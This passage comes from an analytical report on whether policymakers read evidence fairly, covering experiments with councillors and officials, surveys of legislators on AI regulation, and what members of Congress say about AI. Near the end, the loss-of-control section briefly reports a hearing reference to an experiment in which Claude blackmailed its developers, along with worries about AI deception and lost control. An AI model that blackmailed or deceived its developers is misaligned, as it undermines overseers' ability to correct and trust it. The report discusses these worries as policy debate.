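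Extra evidence did not reduce the bias in a further experiment on rehabilitation after injuries, in which councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who would welcome that result and those who would not grew from 28 to 50 percentage points with more evidence. Most of the growth came from the first group, whose success rate rose from 77% to 92%, while the second group's hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but that increase could have been due to chance. It is less certain that the extra evidence made the bias worse.

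Another experiment from the same period tested a possible remedy. People are often more careful when they have to justify their answers, so the researchers told some participants that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The participants, 889 councillors and 2,109 citizens, compared two suppliers of care for the elderly. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose views the numbers most supported and for those whose views they most contradicted.

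| | Numbers supported their views | Numbers contradicted their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Citizens, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to give reasons seems to have made citizens fairer and politicians more biased. The improvement among citizens was only marginally significant, but the two groups clearly reacted differently. Lack of effort doesn't explain the politicians' bias, since in a separate experiment, councillors who expected to justify an answer studied the information for about 29 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the rest.

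Experience in office may explain the result. The requirement had no effect on councillors who had won their first election a year earlier, and the increase in bias came from those who had served for at least five years. When the data contradicted their position, these experienced councillors more often argued from local conditions instead. The researchers did not design the study to make this comparison, so the finding needs confirming. The explanation is plausible, though, because politicians get a lot of practice at defending positions and are rarely rewarded for abandoning them.

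### Officials who did learn

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found US officials more open to evidence. Its 690 participants were state and local policymakers, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. On each issue, about half read a sentence saying that experts at several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. The rest gave their views without reading it. The needle exchange finding fits Democratic positions, and the rent control finding fits Republican ones.

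On a scale from 0 to 1, the expert findings moved policy preferences by 0.09 on rent control, 0.08 on genetically modified food and 0.04 on needle exchanges, though the last shift could be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts on this measure, and Lee concludes that policymakers update in the direction of the evidence whether or not they like what it shows. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published results "nearly perfectly replicable".

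That confirms the calculations, but Lee's appendix gives a reason to interpret them cautiously. Officials who already agree with the experts have little room to move further, which can hide a difference between the parties. When Lee counted only whether officials ended up on the experts' side, the rent control finding raised the share who did by about 5 percentage points among Democrats and 21 among Republicans. The officials probably learned from unwelcome evidence, but they may have learned less from it than from welcome evidence.

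Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied Brazilian officials and measured how far each one moved. They asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. The officials then learned the result of a real study, chosen at random from four, and gave a new estimate. A simple formula describes the change:

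*new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × the study's result*

Here π is the weight the official gives to the study. Under Bayes' rule, π should be large when the official is unsure and the study is precise. On average it was about one-third, so an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read a study that found a gain of 0.1 would revise the estimate to about 0.3.

Responses varied a lot around the average. About 28% of the officials did not change their beliefs at all, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% overshot it, though the coarse answer scale may have exaggerated all three figures. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was apparently smaller than Bayes' rule implies it should be. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news or evidence that confirmed what they already thought.

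Their second experiment is unusual because it measured whether evidence changed policy. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited went. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited sent such letters, and attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that re-election was not their motive.

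The difference in subject may partly explain why officials in Brazil and the United States learned from evidence while Danish councillors misread a simple table. A reminder letter costs little and gives a mayor no party position to defend, whereas the Danish tables concerned a decades-old dispute. The form of the evidence also differed. The Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers, which left room for error, while Lee, like Hjort and colleagues, told officials what the research had found.

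The evidence is mixed on whether officials can tell if research is sound, which they need to do before trusting its conclusions. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment by Daniel Bergan and colleagues with 232 elected local US officials. Evidence from several large studies raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while small studies and anecdotes barely changed it. Ideology had no consistent effect on how officials rated the evidence.

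*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, a larger project, reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. Most of these politicians treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did. More professional politicians were no better at telling the two apart. This matters for AI because people on every side claim enormous effects, often with little data to support them.

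### Does a bigger effect count for more?

Officials can accept good evidence and still respond too little to how much is at stake. Toma and Bell (2022) tested this in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* by asking people to value government programmes that differed in impact. Their policymakers were 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, not politicians, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

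The policymakers' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that they valued a programme with 1% more impact about 0.33% more. If that held over larger differences, they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Members of the public were less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials who said they had experience with evaluating programmes were no more sensitive than the others.

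Toma and Bell also tested two aids. They showed some people two programmes side by side and gave others a calculator that combined several features of a programme into a single measure of impact. These aids raised the policymakers' elasticity by 0.20, to about 0.53. Difficulty with the numbers therefore seems to explain part of the problem, and it is easier to fix than party loyalty. An aide briefing a legislator on AI could, for instance, put a harm that might cost $100 billion next to one that might cost $10 trillion, instead of calling both catastrophic.

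### Stories and expertise about AI

Only one of these experiments was about AI. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories get state legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. Schiff and Schiff registered their plan in advance and, in late 2021, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the US.

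The researchers randomly sent each legislator one of six emails. Some emails told a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered neutral information with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the subject, with some emails covering economic and geopolitical effects of AI and others covering social and ethical ones. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

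Schiff and Schiff counted someone as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. These are relative increases, so a rise from 1% of legislators to 1.34% would count as 34%, as would a rise from 20% to 26.8%. Unsolicited emails to legislators can get very few responses. When Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, sent state legislators a follow-up survey, about 2% of the offices took part.

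Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as persuasive, but a click shows only that a legislator was interested. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards how dangerous they thought AI was, or checked whether their beliefs were accurate. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories meant to win state legislators' support for childcare policies can reduce it instead. Interest in a story doesn't show poor judgement either. Williams's arrest really happened, and it is good evidence that facial recognition can fail, though not of how often.

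Legislators of both parties engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones. This suggests that in late 2021 Democrats did not yet see AI's social harms as their party's issue, and Republicans did not yet see the race with China as theirs. But that was a year before ChatGPT appeared, and many of these legislators had probably never had to take a position on AI.

Legislators in states whose legislatures have more staff and longer sessions engaged much more with every kind of email. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were also more likely to engage. Legislators with the least capacity to study AI may therefore be the hardest to reach by email, even when they want to learn.

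### From these officials to Congress

None of these experiments tested members of Congress. There are only 535 voting members, so a 2% response rate would produce about ten participants. The participants were volunteers, mostly local politicians, foreign legislators or civil servants. Danish councillors are mostly part-time. A member of Congress has more expert help than a councillor, but faces more pressure from donors, journalists and party leaders.

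It is also often unclear who responded. A legislator's assistant may have clicked on Schiff and Schiff's emails. Lee's sample openly included legislative staff, and excluding them barely changed the results. Congressional staff read most of what reaches an office and decide what to pass on, so their errors matter too. But an experiment on an assistant doesn't show what the legislator would have concluded.

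The framing result is the most likely to apply to AI risk in Congress, because it appeared among both legislators and citizens, and nothing about AI should make people less sensitive to wording. Weak sensitivity to scale probably applies too, since the sums involved in AI risk are harder to grasp than those in an ordinary programme budget.

Lee's finding that officials listen to experts applies less fully to AI risk. Officials in that experiment read a conclusion reached by experts at several universities. AI researchers can offer similar conclusions about what current models can do, such as finding flaws in software, and members of both parties might well accept them. But researchers don't agree on the probability of catastrophe. None of these experiments asked officials to revise their estimate of an event that has never happened, so how members would respond to evidence about loss of control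 is conjecture.

The same is true of the Danish result on justification. Members of Congress constantly defend their positions in hearings, debates and interviews. If they react as the experienced councillors did, more debate about AI could make them worse at reading the evidence. But the councillors were defending views on a dispute they had known for years. Many members have not yet taken a public position on loss of control, and they may read a safety report more fairly until they do.

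## Surveys of state and local officials

Experiments show how officials react to new information. Researchers and polling firms have also surveyed officials to learn what they already think about AI. In most of these surveys, Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about AI in general but disagreed more about what government should do. There are large exceptions, and the most detailed surveys predate the AI systems that now cause the most alarm.

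### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Researchers surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, so the surveys approximate a before-and-after measurement of how officials responded to a sudden advance in AI.

The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. That halved the gap from 32 percentage points to 16. The parties differed more about policy than about the effects they expected AI to have.

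Chance probably doesn't explain the Republican shift. Even if only 150 Republicans had answered each time, a rise of 25 points would be more than four times the typical sampling error. Party loyalty doesn't explain it well either, because Republicans moved towards the position that most Democrats already held. The simplest explanation is that many officials saw AI do things they had not expected and concluded that it needed rules, which would roughly meet the evidence test.

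Other explanations are possible. By mid-2023 some leaders of AI companies were asking for regulation, so officials may have been responding to them rather than to the technology. If different officials answered in the second round, those alarmed by ChatGPT may have been more willing to take part. Support for regulation can also rise without people coming to think AI is more dangerous.

### State legislators on risks and remedies

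Slightly earlier, in December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to answer more detailed questions, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. Of these, 96% agreed that AI needs careful management. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

The table shows the questions with figures by party. For the five questions about particular uses of AI, the figures are the share of respondents who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

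| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Personalised recommendations: risks outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving cars: risks outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% | −3 points |
| Automation of work: risks outweigh benefits | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
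| Police use: risks outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Autonomous weapons: risks outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about some risks of AI as well as about remedies. The two largest gaps in the table are about police and weapons, while the two parties gave nearly the same answers about social media recommendations and self-driving cars. They differed most when the user of the AI was an institution that the parties already argued about.

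This looks like issue ownership, and some legislators may have been judging the police or the armed forces instead of the technology. But they had to weigh risks against benefits, so the 33-point gap could come from different beliefs about the risk, different beliefs about the benefit, or different views of how much each matters. For example, a Republican and a Democrat could both think that software for predicting crime will send officers to the wrong neighbourhoods one time in ten. The Republican could still answer that the benefits are larger because he expects the software to prevent more crime than the Democrat does.

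The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the gaps between the parties. The question on policing attributed the criticism to "civil rights groups and some researchers", who argued that such systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods. Democrats tend to trust civil rights groups more than Republicans do, so mentioning them was close to giving a party cue. The question on self-driving cars mentioned malfunctions and hacking without saying who worried about them, and the parties agreed. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the parties differed most on autonomous weapons, and that question named no group either.

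Legislators chose between three approaches to AI: formal regulation, government monitoring and incentives without formal rules, and self-regulation by companies. Among Republicans, 38% chose formal regulation, 53% chose monitoring and incentives, and 8% chose self-regulation. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation and 33% chose monitoring and incentives.

Very few Republicans, therefore, wanted government to stay out altogether. The parties barely differed on whether to start regulating now, so well over half of Republicans probably said yes to regulating, although only 38% wanted formal rules. Some of them must have counted monitoring and incentives as regulation. A politician who says he favours regulating AI may mean something that a colleague in the other party wouldn't call regulation.

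Support also fell as proposals became more specific. Nearly all legislators approved of "careful management", while 45% supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. That was still the second most popular law on the list, after data privacy. Part of the drop may come from the survey's format, because legislators ticked the laws they would support and could leave a box empty. In the four state case studies that Jacobson and colleagues published with the survey, agreement also weakened when bills became more demanding.

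Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI. This disagreement is more about the size of government than about AI, but it could affect how well legislators judge AI later, because a government with few experts of its own has to rely more on companies and advocacy groups for evidence.

Jacobson and colleagues also checked which answers tended to go together, using the 91 legislators who had answered all 12 relevant questions. The main pattern, which accounted for about 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation at one end to concern for ethics and regulation at the other. In late 2021, party was a poor predictor of where a legislator fell on this range. A second pattern, accounting for 21%, linked being a Republican with wanting policymakers to listen to the public.

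### Whom each party would listen to

The same legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. Republicans also ranked the public higher. Democrats ranked academics and international bodies such as the United Nations higher. They probably also ranked the federal government higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

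These rankings matter for the messenger test. AI companies know the most about their own systems but also have the most to lose from strict rules. Academics usually have less money at stake but often have less access to the systems. A legislator can reasonably rank either group first, provided they apply the same standard whatever the group concludes. For example, a legislator who relies on AI companies when they object to a rule should also take them seriously when they warn that their products are dangerous.

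On narrower subjects, both parties gave academics the same rank, second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on national security and economic competition. This fits Lee's experiment, in which officials of both parties moved towards the findings of university experts. However, the survey option combined academic researchers with think tanks, so the parties may have given the same rank to different people, with Republicans thinking of conservative think tanks and Democrats of liberal ones.

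### The effects of a 2% response rate

The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, length of service and chamber, but 65% of respondents were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. This imbalance had little effect on overall support for formal regulation, which would have been about 51% instead of 48% if the sample had matched the actual party split.

A more serious problem is that about 98% of those invited did not take part. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and perhaps more worried. If worried Republicans and worried Democrats were both more likely to reply, the survey would understate any difference between the parties. The invitation also followed the experiment in which Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators stories and facts about AI, so some respondents may still have had AI's dangers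 in mind.

The sample was also small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The 6-point gap on social and ethical risks is therefore compatible with a true gap of more than 20 points, or with Republicans being the more concerned party. The gaps on police, weapons and formal regulation are too large to be due to chance. The apparent agreement on other questions is much less certain, because a survey this small would miss a moderate disagreement.

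No offices in California, Texas, Delaware, Indiana, Nevada or New Jersey took part in the survey. California and Texas are the two most populous states, and many AI companies are based in California. Staff could also respond, so some answers may reflect a staff member's own views, or what they thought the legislator believed.

Finally, AI has changed since the survey. Jacobson and colleagues introduced it with examples such as spam filters, diagnosing skin cancer and identifying people in photographs, which was a fair description in 2021. They didn't ask about loss of control, human extinction or help with making biological weapons. The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet divided state legislators along party lines, but it doesn't measure what either party thinks of frontier models.

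### Ohio legislators in March 2026

A more recent survey, the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, covers only Ohio. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered its anonymous questionnaire, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. The response rate of about 30% was far higher than in the national survey, but the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans.

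If that breakdown is right, 11 Democrats wanted federal regulation, one wanted state regulation and three were undecided. Among Republicans, seven wanted federal regulation, ten wanted state regulation, six were undecided and two thought nobody should regulate AI. With only 25 Republicans, one different answer would have moved the party's figure by four percentage points.

The parties disagreed mainly about which government should act. Republicans may prefer state rules because they believe in states' rights, or because they hold the majority in Ohio's legislature and would write those rules. In either case, their preference is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

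Ohio's legislators were generally positive about AI. Only 10% saw it primarily as a threat to jobs, and one person (3%) said that people should avoid it. But 38% were undecided about whether government should use more AI, and 39% were undecided about whether students should use it for schoolwork.

### Congressional staff

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys, so the nearest substitute is to survey their staff. The firm LSG does this online with senior congressional staff in a series called *The Canvass*, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass End of Year Report* (2025). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* reports that in an edition from no later than May 2024, 71% of Democratic and 55% of Republican staff said their member thought it important for Congress to prioritise legislation on the risks of AI, while 7% of Democratic and 22% of Republican staff said their member thought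 it unimportant.

Majorities in both parties therefore gave AI risk at least some priority, according to people who worked with the members every day. But those people were guessing at the members' opinions, and a member may think legislation is important because voters want it.

Later surveys asked aides for their own views. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series of articles about congressional aides, describes an undated survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse in which 96% of Democratic and 77% of Republican aides wanted government to regulate AI. The rest, 4% and 23%, preferred private industry. The survey gave aides no middle option, but when Jacobson and colleagues offered one to state legislators, most Republicans chose it.

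The table puts the surveys that asked about government regulation side by side. For Ohio it combines those who wanted federal and state rules.

| Who answered | When | Democrats for regulation | Republicans for regulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Local officials | 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Local officials | 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
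| Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Congressional aides | Undated | 96% | 77% | 19 points |

The gaps between the parties are widest in the two surveys from before ChatGPT. Only the two rounds with local officials used methods similar enough to compare, so the surveys as a whole don't show whether the parties have converged since. The others asked different questions of different people, and "regulation" can mean anything from a disclosure form to a ban. In all the surveys, a majority of Democrats supported government regulation, and in every survey since 2023 with a known date, a majority of Republicans did too.

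Another Capitol Pulse survey asked aides which level of government should regulate AI. HillFaith reports that 57.5% of Republican and 57% of Democratic aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules, while 37% of all respondents wanted federal rules alone. The Institute for Family Studies publicised the result in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* on 3 February 2026, when President Trump was pressing for federal rules to replace state ones.

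Most Republican aides gave an answer that conflicted with their president's position. Party cues apparently don't determine every aide's answer, at least in a survey that doesn't involve the aide's boss. But the articles give no sample size, so the figure of 77% support among Republican women could come from only a dozen people. According to the institute's account, the option also described the combination as "reasonable", which may have made people more likely to support it.

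In April 2026, only 5% of Democratic and 18% of Republican congressional staff thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ends, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Republican staff were also more optimistic about the other four bills they were asked about, including the Farm Bill and protections for children online, so the difference probably reflects their party's control of Congress rather than their views on AI. Low expectations also make it easier to express support for regulation, because a member who doubts that a bill will reach a vote can endorse the idea without working out what it would cost or whom it would annoy.

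### Federal policymakers and their own use of AI

The largest recent survey comes from Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on policy. It questioned 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers" between February and April 2026. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation. Cryptocurrencies came second with 34%, followed by healthcare costs with 27%.

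Penta Group published no party breakdown for this question. AI's high ranking also doesn't necessarily mean that respondents greatly feared it. Healthcare already has thousands of pages of federal rules, while AI has few, so someone might worry more about healthcare but see more need for additional rules on AI. A respondent could also have chosen AI because they wanted a light federal law to override stricter state laws.

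The same survey did compare the parties' use of AI. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 69% of Republican and 57% of Democratic policymakers used AI every day, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats did not use it at all in their daily work. Overall, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to say this (30% against 23%).

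The difference is hard to interpret. Republicans may have more first-hand evidence, because regular users learn what AI does well and where it makes mistakes. But people who distrust AI will avoid it, so their views may explain their habits rather than the reverse. Drafting memos with a chatbot also reveals very little about whether a more capable system could evade its operators, since the worst failures would be rare and might occur only in settings that an office worker never sees. A year of safe daily use teaches an official that AI is useful, but should make them only slightly less worried about a catastrophe.

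## What members of Congress say about AI

In 2026, two people tried to classify what members of Congress had said about AI in hearings, interviews, press releases and online posts. One found that Congress had divided along party lines, while the other found almost no party division over how powerful AI might become.

### Two ways of sorting Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, used members' statements and bills to classify them as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. There was enough material to classify 256 members, although the published party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70% of Republicans appeared positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of Democrats appeared critical and fewer than 15% positive.

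Mathur had also emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Communications staff for Democrats called, wrote and texted to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats, about 9% of those in the database, into the mixed group. Without those changes, close to 70% of the Democrats would have been labeled critical. One of the members moved was Dave Min of California, who had said that if politicians didn't prepare for AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands." His office then sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

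For the other classification, from January 2026, an analyst used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to search the web for every member's statements and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Among the rest, ideology did not predict how seriously a member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The analyst named 21 members who took it seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Democrats.

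These 21 differed over what to fear. According to the analyst's notes, ten of the 11 who were not Republicans worried at least somewhat about AI's dangers to humanity or society. At most four of the ten Republicans did, and most of the other Republicans talked mainly about losing to China. The analyst acknowledged that the group is small and that scores from a language model are noisy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mathur's labels combine beliefs about risk with preferences about policy. A member who sponsored a bill to preserve state AI laws was likely to be labeled "critical", while Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, was probably labeled positive for an article about faster permits for AI infrastructure. Neither act shows how dangerous the member thinks AI is. A member can want to build AGI faster because they expect it soon.

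Mathur also reports that AI used to be a bipartisan subject. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of that cooperation had since "ground to a halt". Such a change is plausible, but nobody classified members of Congress the same way in 2024, so its size is unknown.

Parties in other countries divide similarly. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments and used a language model to code the 5,317 about AI and work. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in roughly 80% to 86% of the speeches that took a clear view. Radical-left parties presented it as a threat in about 90%, and social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. The United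 States was among the countries that leaned strongly towards opportunity, but the study gives no separate figures for Democrats and Republicans.

If parties with the same ideology reach the same view of AI in countries with very different economies, the ideology probably came first. Holding office seems to matter too, since governing parties were somewhat more positive about AI than opposition parties even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when Mathur sorted its members, so part of the gap between the parties may come from who was in power.

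### The race with China

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has described AI as a race with China since 2016. In remarks the committee published as *We Must Do Both*, he argues that AI will arrive whatever Americans want and will carry the values of the country that wins. If China wins, he says, AI will become a tool of "global surveillance and control". If he is right, a rule that slows American companies would change who controls the technology without preventing the danger, so even someone who fears AI could reasonably oppose it.

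Some Democrats agree, including Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), he opposes Sanders's proposed moratorium on data-centre construction, arguing that slowing down would let China write the rules.

The argument assumes at least that China is racing, that the American lead is small, and that the proposed rule would use up much of that lead. On the first point, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who say that almost only Westerners promote the strong version of the race story, that many of them profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is between American companies. The promoters' profit motive is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't make the story false.

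OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senator Ted Cruz in May 2025 that the United States was ahead of China in AI, but not by much, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, went further in January 2026, saying the country was "on the precipice of losing" and citing China's new coal-fired power plants. He proposed producing more coal, which Kentucky mines. Data centres need electricity, but the number of coal plants is poor evidence of who has the better models.

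Members rarely estimate how much a particular rule would reduce the US lead in AI, and without that estimate they can cite the race to justify almost anything. The table draws on Liccardo's article and on Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*.

| Member | Policy the member linked to the race |
|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie (R-Kentucky) | Faster permits, and presidential waivers of some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
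| Andy Barr (R-Kentucky) | More coal production |
| Jake Ellzey (R-Texas) | Investment in energy for data centres |
| Brian Mast (R-Florida) | Devices in certain chips that verify their location |
| Gregory Meeks (D-New York) | Limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |
| Sam Liccardo (D-California) | No moratorium on data centres |

The two chip policies address competition with China most directly. Coal and faster permits had supporters long before anyone connected them with AI. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" policies that need judging on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, had a similar worry about the slogan, saying "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

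*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further, arguing that talk of national security turns a choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question of survival. If a member supports a permit bill only after someone mentions China, and the bill does nothing about China, the member is responding to the wording rather than the bill's contents. Nobody has run that experiment on Congress, so the idea that members respond this way remains a suspicion.

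### Growth and the cost of rules

Republicans also argue against regulation for reasons unrelated to China. Tom McClintock of California told Mathur that AI could bring a "quantum leap in the quality of life" and that government should stay out of the way. The best version of this argument is that regulation can deprive people of benefits without their noticing. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a libertarian criticism of both parties, cites AlphaFold, an AI system that cut the time needed to predict a protein's structure from years to hours. If a rule had delayed it, patients would have waited longer for new drugs and never known why. Such delays should count against regulation, though a law that applied only to the largest general-purpose models might not have affected AlphaFold.

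Cruz says that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes the gap to technology and to shale oil and gas, and he blames heavy regulation for Europe's lack of large technology companies.

This claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Cruz himself attributes part of the gap to shale, and America's population also grew much faster than Europe's, which by itself raises total output. Europe has many languages and smaller capital markets, so its technology companies might have struggled under American rules too. Even if regulation caused most of the gap, that would show that rules can be expensive, which matters when choosing how to respond to AI risks but isn't evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

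Cruz accepts regulation where he sees a demonstrated harm. With Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, he wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Act is consistent with his broader position that companies should act first and Congress should legislate once the victims are identifiable, an approach that works badly for irreversible harms.

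### Jobs, consumers and concentrated wealth

The Democratic case starts with how AI's benefits and harms are distributed. Greg Landsman of Ohio told Mathur that government was failing to protect people from extreme concentration of wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Chellie Pingree of Maine asked what a member could tell constituents who were losing their jobs. In its strongest form, the argument is that AI companies keep most of the profits while other people bear much of the expense and harm, so the companies will take more risk than the public would choose. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AGI, and people can already check parts of it, for example by looking at their electricity bills.

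Sanders goes furthest, arguing that companies built AI from the public's writing, art and posts, so the public should own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. His argument is about fairness, so evidence about risk can't settle it.

Sanders's forecast about jobs is easier to test. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), which he commissioned, warns that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. But employers won't necessarily cut a job because a machine could do some of its tasks. The machine also has to be cheaper and reliable enough, and the worker may do other tasks instead. ChatGPT's estimate also adds little independent evidence, since it partly reflects what people have already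 published.

In a critique, AEI, a free-market think tank, raised the serious objection that small changes in method have moved such forecasts from 47% of jobs to 9%. AEI also argues, less convincingly, that 100 million is small compared with the 480 to 720 million times that Americans would leave or lose a job in a normal decade. Most people who leave or lose a job move to another one, whereas Sanders is worried about jobs that disappear.

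Democrats also exaggerate Republican inaction. Ted Lieu of California said he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed this term, according to his office. The Take It Down Act is such a law, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Congress had, however, passed nothing on catastrophic risk.

### Loss of control

Some members of both parties worry about losing control of AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country that lost control of its AI could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research.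 Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was "not paying attention."

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has argued for taking the danger of human extinction from AI seriously even if the chance is only one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens." His reasoning is proportionate, since a large enough harm matters even when it is unlikely, but it is incomplete because it leaves out what a remedy would cost and how much it would reduce the chance.

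Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, says he has become much more worried about AI over five years. He compares AI systems to living things, many of which evolved to deceive. His change of mind is a good sign under the evidence test, but his analogy is weaker support than an experiment like the one Dunn mentioned. Experiments also have limits, because a model that blackmails someone in an artificial test may rarely or never do so in ordinary use. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, expressed his values without estimating the danger when he said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

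*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held ten months after that hearing. Some members' worries were typical of their parties. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let the US military use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's effect on the climate. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

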